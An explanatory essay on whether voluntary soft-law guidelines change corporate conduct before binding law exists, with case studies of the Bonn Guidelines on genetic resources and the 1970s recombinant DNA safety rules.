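# Whether non-binding international guidelines change industry conduct before binding law exists

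## What non-binding guidelines are and how their effect can be measured

Soft law consists of rules meant to guide conduct that no court or agency can enforce as law. Governments, international bodies, trade associations and companies all write such rules, often years before a legislature passes a binding one. Soft law exists for clinical trials, genetic engineering, the marketing of infant formula and, more recently, the development of artificial intelligence. The usual reason for it is that new technologies change faster than regulators can act, and soft law fills the gap, as Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, explains in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He also gives the usual objection, that the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" do not. If that is right, a guideline could have high compliance and still have changed nothing, because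 the firms that follow it would have behaved well without it.

### Soft law and its three dimensions

Rules can be binding to different degrees. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, describe rules by three properties, each of which can be stronger or weaker independently of the others. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority a third party, such as a court or an agency, has to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it. A national statute that caps emissions of a pollutant is high on all three. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise, but its signatories made clear that it was not legally binding and gave hardly anyone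 authority to apply it.

Abbott and colleagues place recommendations and guidelines near the bottom of the scale of obligation, just above texts whose drafters expressly deny any intent to bind. Guidelines differ much more in precision, and compliance can be measured only if a guideline is precise enough. For example, the main trade association of the American chemical industry created a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal gas disaster had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Its pollution code required member firms to keep reducing wastes and releases but set no level. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a firm could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. When no outside body has authority to interpret a rule that loose, the firms end up interpreting it themselves.

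A precisely worded rule may not constrain anybody. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 would not change their speed, while a sign reading "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40.

Delegation is usually weak. Researchers at Arizona State University catalogued 634 soft-law programmes on AI from 2001 to 2019. Only about 30% of them publicly mention any means of enforcement or implementation, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*.

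Here, a guideline is a soft-law text that an outside body addresses to companies, which need not have agreed to it. A pledge is a company's public promise about its own conduct, with no legal penalty for breaking it. The difference matters for research because a pledge comes with a list of signatories, which a guideline usually lacks.

Technical standards are detailed specifications for a product or process, which Abbott and colleagues code as low in obligation, high in precision and low in delegation. A firm may follow a standard simply because its product has to work with everyone else's. Marchant argues in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that guidelines work better where every company gains from following them, and that AI raises the harder problem of guidelines that reduce profits, for example by ruling out ways of manipulating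 users. High compliance with a technical standard is therefore poor evidence that firms will follow a guideline that costs them money. Standards were a small part of the Arizona State collection. *Soft law 2.0* counts 60 among the 634 programmes, while principles, recommendations and strategies made up 79%.

### Adoption, compliance and effect

Adoption is a firm's formal acceptance of a text, by signing a pledge or announcing that it will follow a guideline. Compliance is conduct that matches the text, whatever the reason. Effect is the part of compliance that would not have occurred without the text.

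A count of signatures measures only adoption. King and Lenox describe how a firm can adopt a code in form while avoiding the expensive changes in behaviour. The code then hides poor performance, because outsiders can't tell good performers from bad ones.

Compliance without effect is harder to spot. The clearest illustrations come from treaties between states. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so compliance was nearly perfect (leaving aside Soviet catch data that later turned out to be false) and behaviour hardly changed. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, uses the case to argue that a compliance rate alone is close to meaningless. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, adds the example of Russia under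 the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. The protocol measured cuts against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia had already made huge reductions by the time it ratified, for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Similarly, a company can keep a pledge without changing its conduct if it pledges only what it already does.

A rule can also change behavior when most people break it. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, yet they probably drive more slowly than they would with no limit. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a standard of "reasonableness" in the 1990s, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first months, although Raustiala notes that many were visitors whom the new rule may have attracted. Counting the drivers who keep to the limit misses most of this effect. For firms too, where the data allow, it is better to measure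 how much their conduct changed than to count how many complied.

Raustiala also gives a reason to expect non-binding texts in particular to have some effect. Governments that care about compliance avoid binding themselves to targets they might miss, so many treaties demand little. For North Sea pollution, governments accepted far more ambitious targets in non-binding form, stated as percentage cuts in major pollutants. He judges those targets fairly effective, and some later became binding. This evidence is at best suggestive about industry conduct, because it rests on a judgement about what governments would otherwise have done, and because governments that review one another's progress at a high political level are in a different position from firms competing for customers.

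### Three other explanations for good conduct

If most signatories of a pledge comply, one possible reason is that willing firms sign first. A firm that already meets the terms has to change the least when it signs, so signatories will meet the terms more often than other firms from the day they sign.

A simple comparison of participants with non-participants can be badly misleading, as the chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care programme shows. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, followed 2,735 American chemical plants belonging to 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. During the 1990s, air pollution, weighted for toxicity and measured relative to plant size, fell by 11.8% a year among participants and by 2.6% among non-participants. But when the study compared statistically similar plants and corrected for firms' choice to join, it found no reduction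 attributable to the programme. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants did 7–9% worse.

Nobody can tell in advance whether self-selection will make a programme look better or worse than it is. Firms with the hardest pollution problems may join to learn from the others, which would make the programme look worse in a simple comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger concluded that this kind of selection dominated in their sample. The raw comparison still strongly favoured members, presumably because of other differences between the plants, such as size and type of product, which their model also took into account.

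Firms might also have acted without the guideline. Conduct may improve in the year a guideline appears because a cleaner process has become cheaper or a scandal has frightened the whole industry. Raustiala's extreme example is the economic collapse of the former Soviet states, which closed enough industry to produce perfect compliance with many environmental treaties without any government having to implement them.

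Finally, firms may be acting because they expect a law. A company that sees a bill coming may change its products early because refitting them later would cost more, and a guideline from the same period then gets credit for a change the bill caused. The two influences are hard to separate because a guideline can itself work through the expectation of law. Meyer calls a rule effective when it is a "but-for" cause of conduct, meaning that the conduct would have been different without it. If firms would have prepared for the same law in the same way without the guideline, the guideline had no effect. If firms learned from it what the law was likely to contain, or came to believe because of it that good behaviour might head the law off, the guideline did have an effect, but that effect depends on the threat of law and may disappear with it.

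### A worked example

In an industry where some firms sign a pledge and others do not, a researcher could observe compliance in both groups before and after the pledge.

| | Before the pledge | After the pledge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| Non-signatories | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

After the pledge the gap between the groups is 80 − 40 = 40 points, and a press release might well present it as the pledge's achievement. Yet 30 of those points were there before anybody signed. The better estimate subtracts the change among non-signatories from the change among signatories:

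(80 − 70) − (40 − 40) = 10 points.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the pledge, compliance in both groups would have changed by the same number of points, even if the groups started at different levels. The assumption is needed because no one can observe what the signatories would have done without the pledge, so the method uses the non-signatories' flat trend to estimate it.

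If the assumption holds, the subtraction removes any constant difference between willing firms and the rest, and any trend that affects the whole industry equally. It does not correct for willing firms already improving faster than the others. If the signatories would have reached 78% without the pledge, its true effect would be 2 points, and the estimate of 10 would be five times too large. An approaching law causes the same problem if it worries signatories more than other firms, which is plausible when the signatories are the large firms that regulators watch.

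The estimate can also be too low. Suppose customers start asking every supplier about the pledge, and compliance among non-signatories rises from 40% to 45% as a result. The calculation now gives 5 points, even though the pledge raised compliance in both groups. The assumption is more believable, though still not certain, if compliance in the two groups moved in parallel for several years before the pledge.

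### Four channels

A text without legal force can still change conduct if a firm loses more by breaching it than by complying. That loss can come through the firm's reputation, its contracts, institutions adopting the text, or the expectation that binding law will follow.

Companies may follow a guideline to protect their reputation if customers, investors, employees or other firms in the industry would think worse of them for breaking it. Rival firms care because the public often blames a whole industry for the conduct of one member. Reputation can only have this effect if outsiders can see the breach. If it does affect conduct, compliance should be better on visible points than on hidden ones, and it should improve after someone publishes a ranking or names an offender.

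Contracts can make a voluntary rule enforceable between two parties. A large buyer can make compliance a condition of purchase, and an insurer can make it a condition of cover. Evidence of this effect would be such a clause together with better compliance among firms that sell to these buyers than among similar firms that do not. A case in which a supplier lost a contract over a breach would be stronger evidence.

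Institutional uptake means that funders, regulators, journals, universities or trade bodies adopt a guideline as part of their own rules. Some of these institutions are gatekeepers, which control something a company needs, such as publication, funding or market approval. A gatekeeper supplies what Abbott and colleagues call delegation, which the original guideline lacked. Conduct should then change on the date of the gatekeeper's rule, which may be years after the guideline, and mainly among firms that need what the gatekeeper controls.

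A firm that expects legislation may comply with a guideline to prevent the law or to prepare for it. Regulators sometimes encourage this deliberately. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) mention agencies in Japan and Europe that use the threat of stricter rules to bring firms into voluntary programmes. Existing law can also give firms a reason to comply. Marchant suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could treat a broken public commitment as a deceptive practice, and that courts could use a voluntary standard as a measure of reasonable care. If firms comply because they expect legislation, compliance should rise as a bill advances and fall back when the bill fails.

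### Research designs that improve on counting signatures

The simplest improvement is to study a rule that takes effect on a known date. If conduct changes abruptly on that date, slow trends such as falling costs are unlikely to explain the change. Researchers need records from well before the date and have to check that no other rule began at the same time. If firms prepare early, the change will be more gradual and harder to detect.

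A comparison group deals with trends more directly, but a suitable one can be hard to find. If a guideline addresses every firm in an industry, the comparison has to come from countries, products or types of firm outside its scope. If firms choose whether to join, the researcher needs to find something that influences joining but does not directly affect the conduct being studied. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found such an influence in companies with several plants. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey may lead the whole company to join Responsible Care, but gives it no direct reason to cut pollution at its plant in Louisiana. Any change in pollution at the Louisiana plant then gives some evidence of the effect of membership itself, provided that improvements at one plant do not make it much cheaper to clean up another.

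Neither design is very reliable if firms report their own compliance. Members of Responsible Care assessed their own progress, and until 2002 the programme had no third-party certification. In an audit, an outsider inspects records or premises instead of relying on the firm's account. In a test purchase, an investigator poses as an ordinary customer, tries to buy something on terms that the guideline forbids, and records whether the seller agrees. A single round of test purchases measures only compliance. To estimate an effect, investigators have to make test purchases before and after a deadline, both at firms that signed and at firms that did not.

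## The Bonn Guidelines on genetic resources, 2002 to 2014

Companies develop drugs, enzymes, seeds and cosmetics from plants, animals and microbes that come from other countries. Lawyers call genetic material of actual or potential value a genetic resource, and a company may need only a few grams of soil to obtain it. For a long time, companies regarded genetic resources as the common heritage of mankind, free for anyone to collect.

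The Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that opened for signature in June 1992, confirms in Article 15 that states have sovereign rights over their natural resources. A collector needs the prior informed consent of the country that provides the genetic resources, unless that country decides otherwise. Governments must also take measures to share research results and commercial benefits fairly with that country, on terms both sides agree. This arrangement is known as access and benefit-sharing. The treaty binds only governments, so a drug company has to share results or benefits only if a national law or a contract requires it. Laird and Wynberg's *The Commercial Use of Biodiversity* (2005) reports that only 26 of the 188 member countries had adopted access laws and procedures by 2005.

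In April 2002 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the Bonn Guidelines to help fill this gap. The guidelines, annexed to *COP 6 Decision VI/24*, are voluntary for everyone, including governments. They are meant for officials preparing access laws and for the companies, institutes and communities that negotiate contracts. They cover all genetic resources except human ones.

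### Duties of users and providers

Under the Guidelines, a user of genetic resources should obtain consent before collecting anything, keep to the purposes the consent covers, and ask again if the purpose changes. The user should also keep documents that prove consent and origin, and pass the original conditions on to any third party who receives the material. Research should take place in the providing country as far as possible. A provider should supply only what it has the right to supply and try not to impose arbitrary restrictions. Each government should name a national focal point, an office that tells applicants whose permission they need.

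Prior informed consent here means an authority allows the collection after learning what the applicant intends to do. The Guidelines list 15 items that an application could contain, including the type and quantity of material, the collecting area, the intended use, the research location, any third parties and the expected benefits. Mutually agreed terms are the conditions that the user and provider then negotiate and put in a written agreement.

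An appendix to the Guidelines lists ten examples of monetary benefits, including a fee per sample, payments when research reaches a milestone, royalties and joint ownership of patents. It also lists 17 non-monetary benefits, such as training, shared research results, access to databases and technology transfer. Neither list includes amounts, because the drafters left the parties to decide what was fair in each case. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the text is fairly precise about procedure and very imprecise about outcome. An outsider could check whether a consent document exists. But a contract that offers a small sample fee and a training course fits the Guidelines about as well as one that offers a 5% royalty, so compliance with the benefit-sharing part is almost impossible to measure.

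### One sample from permit to product

Suppose an enzyme company wants bacteria from the mud of a hot alkaline lake. If the country has an access law, the company must apply to the national authority, describe the project and get a permit. Otherwise, it may have nobody to apply to.

The company and a local research institute then sign a material transfer agreement, a contract that sets the conditions on which one organisation hands biological material to another. A second appendix to the Guidelines suggests terms for this contract. It could describe the mud samples, limit their use to research on industrial enzymes, and require new consent and a new contract for any other use. It could also forbid the company to pass on the bacteria unless the recipient accepts the same conditions. Other suggested clauses cover patents, benefit sharing, choice of law and dispute settlement.

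The Guidelines advise users to ask for permission again when the purpose changes. If a signed contract includes this as a clause, the institute can sue over a breach, and the parties can agree on penalty fees in advance. However, a contract binds only those who sign it, so a laboratory that later buys the bacteria from the company has no obligation to the institute unless the company wrote the conditions into the sale.

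Projects usually need several contracts. *Access and Benefit-Sharing Arrangements Existing in Specific Sectors* (Laird and Wynberg, 2008) describes the International Cooperative Biodiversity Groups, an American programme that funds drug discovery partnerships. Its 18 five-year grants produced more than 110 contracts, and most partnerships ended up with three to seven that worked together. An official of the US National Institutes of Health told Laird and Wynberg that negotiators start from a model agreement and nearly always change it greatly. That makes it hard to trace a clause in a finished contract back to the Guidelines.

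Once the mud reaches the company's laboratory, the institute can see very little of what happens to it. Most companies track material in internal databases that outsiders cannot access. A scientist extracts DNA from the mud and puts an interesting gene into a common laboratory bacterium, which produces the enzyme, so the company never has to return to the lake. In earlier decades, the need for a second batch gave companies a reason to stay on good terms with their suppliers. Researchers can also send the gene's sequence to other laboratories as a computer file, then use it to search for a similar gene in an organism from elsewhere and develop that one instead. For these reasons, Laird and Wynberg concluded that bar codes on physical samples no longer protect providers as well as they once did.

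A patent application might reveal where a gene came from, but the Guidelines only suggest that governments consider encouraging applicants to disclose this. Providers have sometimes learned of a product by accident. Genencor, a biotechnology company with operations in the Netherlands and the United States, ran a feature in its annual report for 2000 suggesting that a useful enzyme had come from Kenyan lakes. The feature led to public attention to Kenya's claims against the company, according to Laird and Wynberg. Kenya might not have had a case without it.

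Some organisations have tried to attach conditions to data. The Venter Institute, which sampled marine microbes around the world, made users of its genetic database agree to name the country of origin in publications and to contact that country's focal point before any commercial use. This extends the contract to people who never handle the physical sample. The institute still relies on users to report their own commercial plans.

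Partners in the International Cooperative Biodiversity Groups track samples closely, partly because a mislabelled sample can waste months of work. A serious breach would normally lead to a lawsuit, and reportedly there has never been one. The partners may have kept their promises, which is plausible because they must report findings to one another. Where providers can't follow their material, the absence of lawsuits is much weaker evidence of compliance.

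### What a royalty is worth

In drug development, about one sample in 10,000 leads to a commercial product, and royalties usually range from 3% to 5% of net sales, according to Laird and Wynberg. The other figures in this example are invented. An institute supplies 1,000 samples at $100 each and negotiates a 3% royalty. A successful drug would have net sales of $200 million a year for ten years.

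- Sample fees: 1,000 × $100 = $100,000
- Royalties from one successful drug: 3% × $200 million × 10 = $60 million
- Expected number of successful drugs: 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1
- Expected royalties: 0.1 × $60 million = $6 million

The institute has roughly a 90% chance of never receiving a royalty. If payments would begin about 13 years from now and the institute discounts future money at 10% a year, the expected $6 million is worth around $1.2 million today. That value halves to $0.6 million if the company would not pay unprompted and the institute has only an even chance of learning that a finished drug came from its sample.

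Industrial enzymes reach the market sooner but earn much less. In the 2008 study, Laird and Wynberg divided the annual turnover of Novozymes, a Danish enzyme company, by its 600 products and got an average of $2.5 million each. A 1% royalty on a product with that turnover would be $25,000 a year.

Experienced negotiators want benefits early in the project, whether or not a product ever appears. Over 14 years, the drug company AstraZeneca invested more than $100 million in a partnership with Griffith University in Queensland, Australia. The university obtained screening equipment, robotics and trained chemists, and became one of the leading centres for this kind of research before the partnership had brought any drug to market. A European programme manager complained to Laird and Wynberg that governments too often care only about royalties, although he estimated that 99.9% of cases will never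 produce any.

### Contracts older than the Guidelines

In 1991 the American drug company Merck signed an agreement with INBio, a private non-profit biodiversity institute in Costa Rica. Merck paid $1 million for samples from plants, insects and microbes, and promised a royalty, at an undisclosed rate, on any resulting product. INBio committed a tenth of the initial payment and half of any royalties to conservation in Costa Rica. The Guidelines later included up-front payments, royalties and contributions to conservation among their examples, but this agreement contained all three 11 years before the Guidelines existed and several months before the Convention opened for signature.

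Other well-known arrangements also predate the Guidelines. AstraZeneca's partnership with Griffith University began in 1993, and so did the International Cooperative Biodiversity Groups. Ball Horticulture, an American plant breeder, signed its contract with South Africa's national botanical institute in 1999. The Guidelines' drafters probably based their lists on agreements like these. All these companies would have counted as compliant in 2002 without changing anything.

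The Guidelines could still have spread the practice to companies that had never signed such a contract. If they did, the change should be visible after 2002 in the industries that were furthest behind in adopting it.

### What companies did after 2002

The fullest evidence comes from two studies that the Convention's secretariat commissioned from Laird and Wynberg. For the first, in 2005, they held about 40 interviews, 28 of them with researchers and industry representatives. Seven of the 28 worked in pharmaceuticals and only one in food and beverages. For the second, they interviewed more than 40 people, collected contracts and examined seven cases in detail. They picked the cases to illustrate different kinds of arrangement, so we can't estimate a compliance rate from the studies. Companies that agree to discuss their contracts probably also have better ones than those that decline.

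In 2005 Laird and Wynberg reported that larger and more socially responsible companies no longer considered genetic resources free for the taking. In pharmaceuticals, a package of money, training and equipment had become standard. They credited this change to the Convention and the policy debate around it, but not to the Guidelines, which they mentioned mainly for advising each country to name an authority. Most countries had not done so.

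Laird and Wynberg found much less change in other industries. Horticultural companies often bought from collectors who worked without any government approval, and mixed new plants into old breeding stock until nobody could prove where a trait came from. Laird and Wynberg cite a German survey by Holm-Müller and colleagues, which found that only 14% of the companies that used genetic resources knew of the Convention and its legal obligations. Three years after that survey, they wrote that most companies in cosmetics, fragrances, botanical medicine and food were still unaware of their obligations. The Bonn Guidelines had the most room to change behaviour in these industries, but six years after their adoption there was little sign that they had. A few companies, such as the Brazilian cosmetics maker Natura, were exceptions.

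Kern (2006), in *The pharmaceutical industry and access and benefit-sharing*, judged the industry more harshly than Laird and Wynberg, who thought it relatively good. He told a workshop on the German island of Vilm that drug companies, acting voluntarily, carried out the Convention's access and benefit-sharing provisions "only to a very limited extent". His abstract does not include how many companies he studied or how he judged them, so his finding deserves less weight than its frequent use in arguments for binding law suggests. He also assessed the Convention's provisions in general and did not separate out the effect of the Guidelines. The two accounts may not conflict much, because Laird and Wynberg described the terms that a responsible company would offer when it went collecting, whereas Kern described the whole industry, including companies that offered nothing.

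Governments viewed the Guidelines more favourably. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Bonn Guidelines*, the Convention's members declared in 2004 that the text was making "a useful contribution" to national rules and contracts. In the same decision, they acknowledged that some developing countries lacked the capacity to use it fully. This is the judgement of the body that wrote the text, and it does not show how many contracts changed.

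Publicity had a more visible influence. South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research patented an appetite suppressant from Hoodia, a succulent plant, without consulting or acknowledging the San people, who had long used it against hunger and had not consented to the patent. After international press coverage, the council agreed to share its income with them. But concern for their reputation also gave companies a reason to keep quiet. A manager at Diversa, an American enzyme company, observed that accusations of biopiracy (taking biological material without fair compensation) usually fell on the companies that disclosed most. Diversa had announced its agreement with Yellowstone National Park believing that both sides gained, and the resulting controversy stopped the project for years.

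### The industry's own guidelines

Trade associations responded with their own guidelines. The Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), the world's largest association of biotechnology companies, issued guidelines on bioprospecting, the search for useful organisms, in June 2005. The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA) issued its own in 2006.

The IFPMA text repeats the central points of the Bonn Guidelines. Members should obtain prior informed consent, put the agreed terms into a formal contract and avoid harming traditional uses of a plant when they commercialise it. In return, governments should appoint focal points, pass access laws, negotiate in good faith and accept arbitration of disputes.

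The timing of both texts suggests that the prospect of law mattered more than the Bonn Guidelines, although both look like institutional uptake. In February 2004 the Convention's members instructed a working group to negotiate an international regime on access and benefit-sharing, according to a paper by EFPIA and vfa, the European and German drug industry associations. BIO issued its guidelines 16 months after that decision and more than three years after the Bonn Guidelines. Laird and Wynberg likewise linked the industry's renewed interest partly to the negotiations and to proposals that patent applicants disclose the origin of their material. In the preamble to their guidelines, IFPMA's members state that they wish to help develop the regime. The associations may therefore have written their guidelines mainly to influence or prepare for the coming treaty, using vocabulary from the Bonn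 text.

There is little evidence that members followed these texts. Interpharma, the association of Swiss research-based drug companies, states that its members follow the IFPMA guidelines, but an outsider would need to see the permits and contracts to confirm this.

### Why large drug companies stopped collecting

While officials debated how companies should share the benefits of natural products, many large drug companies were giving up research on them. According to Laird and Wynberg, by early 2008 only Novartis, Wyeth, Merck and Sanofi-Aventis still had sizeable programmes covering every stage of the work. Bristol-Myers Squibb, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline had closed theirs. Some in the industry blamed the Convention for the decline.

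Scientific and commercial changes offer a good alternative explanation for the decline in natural products research. In the 1980s companies developed machines that could test very large numbers of compounds against a chosen biological target. Mixtures from plants and microbes suited these machines badly, because a chemist had to separate each mixture to find out which ingredient had worked. From the late 1980s companies put billions of dollars into combinatorial chemistry, which joins chemical building blocks in many combinations to make huge sets of synthetic compounds. They also lost interest in antibiotics, an area where natural products had traditionally been strong, because patients take them only briefly. In a list that appears in Laird and Wynberg's 2005 study, Koehn and Carter give four scientific and commercial reasons for the decline, followed by uncertainty over the Convention,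 which they qualify with "possibly".

Many of the closures came after 1992, so their dates fit both explanations, but their scope is more informative. A company worried only about foreign permits could have kept testing its existing collections and microbes from its own country. Several Japanese companies did this, collecting mainly in Japan. The companies that shut down whole programmes gave up domestic material too, which access rules can't easily explain. Natural products were also still yielding new drugs. They and their direct derivatives made up 34% of new small-molecule drugs between 1981 and mid-2006, and companies became interested in them again when combinatorial chemistry gave disappointing results.

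Access rules influenced where and how companies collected. Some interviewees avoided Brazil and India, where a permit took one to three years. Others worked only through a few trusted institutes that could handle the paperwork and guarantee legal title. The rules may also have tipped the balance against natural-product departments already struggling for funding within their companies, but changes in drug discovery were probably the main cause of the closures.

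The closures also make compliance harder to interpret. A company that collects nothing breaks no access rule, so industry compliance could rise simply because fewer companies were collecting. Much of the collecting moved to universities, public institutes and small discovery firms, which later license promising compounds to large companies. EFPIA's *Nagoya Protocol* quotes Laird and Wynberg on this shift. The large company that sells the drug may then be two or three contracts away from the country that supplied the plant.

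### Critics and industry on a binding protocol

Kern's finding led him to conclude that the Convention needed a legally binding protocol based on the Bonn Guidelines. Civil society groups were blunter in Public Eye's *Aufruf der Zivilgesellschaft zu Beginn der 7. Verhandlungen der ABS-Arbeitsgruppe* (2009), a statement for the opening of a negotiating session. They argued that years of delay had helped organised biopiracy spread, and threatened to name and shame governments that kept obstructing the talks. Their argument rests on a weakness in the contracts, which leave a provider country to enforce its rights against companies and laboratories abroad. A company that never signed a contract runs almost no risk if its home country has no duty to check.

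Industry representatives answered that companies could not follow rules that did not exist. A seed company told Laird and Wynberg that the official list of focal points was window dressing. When Dutch seed companies asked one Latin American focal point whose consent they needed, it replied "everybody". In Brazil, 19 institutes and several foreign companies started a project on ornamental plants in 2002 and abandoned it in 2006 because of the bureaucracy. The University of Utah spent three years negotiating its first commercial research agreement in the Philippines. The government later drafted new rules that set a royalty of 3% of gross sales. The university thought the most any company would accept was 3–5% of net sales, to be split with a local partner.

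At a panel in Geneva in November 2009, industry representatives warned that parts of a binding agreement might harm business and still fail to protect biodiversity, as IP-Watch's *Biodiversity negotiations need to allow for flexibility in business, industry says* (2009) reported. A representative of the European drug industry conceded that business needed some legal certainty. The industry therefore opposed only certain kinds of binding rule, and its own guidelines had asked governments to pass access laws.

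The complaint about unclear rules is convincing for companies that tried to get permission and failed. It came from the companies themselves, but the small number of countries with access laws supports it. It does not explain the German survey, because a company that has never heard of the Convention cannot have been put off by a missing focal point. Clear rules alone did not always help. Ecuador had taken part in access policy for 15 years and belonged to a regional access regime, yet an agreement in the Galapagos went badly because neither the company nor the local research institution knew the rules.

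Governments and companies were both describing failures to follow the same voluntary text, and because it bound neither side, each could point to the other's failure. Most governments had not said who could give consent, although the Guidelines asked them to. Many companies had not obtained consent as the Guidelines asked, some because they could find nobody to ask and others because they had never looked.

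### The Nagoya Protocol

The Convention's members adopted the Nagoya Protocol in October 2010, and it came into force in October 2014. It is a clear case of voluntary guidelines hardening into binding law, as it includes the Guidelines' provisions on prior informed consent, mutually agreed terms, national focal points and competent authorities. Its annex repeats their lists of ten monetary and 17 non-monetary benefits almost word for word. The preamble, reprinted in the UK Government's *Nagoya Protocol* (2025), recognises the importance of legal certainty over access, which industry had been demanding for years.

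The Protocol's largest addition is a set of requirements for the countries where users work. The Guidelines had listed seven measures that these countries "could consider", such as voluntary certificates and help with alleged breaches. The Protocol requires member countries to take measures to ensure that genetic resources used within their borders were obtained in line with the providing country's access law. They must also designate checkpoints, which are offices that collect information from users about the source of their material and the consent for it. A permit that a provider country registers internationally serves as a certificate of compliance. A company's home country can therefore question it about a sample from abroad, even if the company has no contract with the provider.

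The Protocol still binds companies only through national law. The United States, home to five of the ten largest drug companies by sales in 2006, never ratified the Convention and does not belong to the Protocol. American companies face the new rules when they collect genetic resources or do research in member countries.

Research since 2014 covers awareness more than compliance. *Access and Benefit Sharing Key Points for Policy Makers The Pharmaceutical Industry* (2015) reports that drug companies, mainly large ones, were better informed about the Convention than many other industries. *Access and Benefit Sharing Key Points for Policy Makers Industrial Biotechnology* (2015) reports that awareness in that industry was limited and growing slowly, and that most companies did not think access and benefit-sharing applied to them. Both briefs appeared within about a year of the Protocol's entry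 into force, too early to test its effects fairly. A decade later, Harrison (2025), in *Déjà Vu, All Over Again*, was still examining whether researchers were right to fear that rights over traditional knowledge would discourage drug development. Awareness and fear of the rules do not show what share of collectors obtain consent, or whether that share rose after 2014.

Binding law has not restored provider countries' ability to see how their genetic material is used either. The 2015 biotechnology brief notes that scientists increasingly exchange genetic information digitally and combine genes from many countries in one engineered organism. A checkpoint can ask a company for the permit that came with a physical sample, but a gene sequence from a public database may come with no permit.

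## Safety rules for recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1990

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. If they put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the foreign gene each time it divides and may also produce the protein the gene encodes, such as human insulin.

In the early 1970s nobody knew whether bacteria carrying recombinant DNA could make people ill. Scientists proposed the first safety rules themselves, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, adopted them almost at once. The Bonn Guidelines never had a comparable body to enforce them. But the NIH had power only over the universities and institutes it funded, and companies could use the technique without its money.

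### The moratorium and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A microbiologist at another laboratory telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that step after consulting other scientists (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

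A newly discovered enzyme soon made it much easier to splice DNA. In 1973 participants at a research conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy chose Berg to lead a committee. The committee's open letter of July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, called on scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. It also asked them to put off experiments joining DNA from animal viruses to other viral DNA or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria exchange. The committee wanted an international meeting on the hazards and guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

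The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes this moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. The request was also modest, covering a few kinds of experiment for about seven months. Still, at least one scientist changed course in the middle of his work. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama told hundreds of colleagues in a 16-page memorandum that he would stop making new bacterial plasmids of the kind the letter described.

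In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how recombinant DNA work could resume. About 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. A few worked for companies, including Merck, General Electric and the drug maker Searle. The scientists discussed two kinds of protection. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory through equipment, building design and working practices. Biological containment uses bacteria, plasmids or viruses too weak to survive if they escape.

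On the third evening of the Asilomar conference, a panel of lawyers described what a court might do to a laboratory that caused an infection, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The next morning they agreed by a large majority that work should proceed with safeguards, and four or five people voted against the full statement. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) published the final version that June as *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*.

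The day after the Asilomar conference, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee held its first meeting and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

The Asilomar agreements did not restrain everyone for long. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, who became NIH director in 1975, recalls that by the spring of 1976 the agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". He was defending his decision to issue detailed guidelines without first completing an environmental impact statement, so he had a reason to stress the urgency. But he was also admitting that his own grant holders were becoming restless, and he had little reason to invent that.

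### How the NIH guidelines worked

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. Grant holders had to follow them, although they were not regulations and most of their provisions used "should". NIH had changed some provisions to "shall" after a public hearing.

A university biologist who wanted to put a rat gene into *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain, first had to find out which class the guidelines put her experiment in. The class depended mainly on where the DNA came from and what would receive it. The guidelines prohibited some experiments, including any deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment. For each permitted class, they set a level of physical containment, from P1, which was close to ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which required a maximum-security laboratory. They also set a level of biological containment, which determined how weak the bacterium and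 the plasmid had to be.

Her university's biosafety committee then reviewed the plan and the laboratory. The university had to send NIH a signed memorandum of understanding and agreement, and she needed NIH approval before changing an ongoing project. If she broke the rules, NIH could suspend her grants, end them or attach conditions to them. Later rules for buyers of synthetic DNA also rely on funding conditions.

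At first NIH made most of the decisions. According to Fredrickson, scientists preferred this because they did not want local committees second-guessing their experiments. This arrangement caused long delays. The rules barely changed for two and a half years, partly because NIH had included no procedure for revising them.

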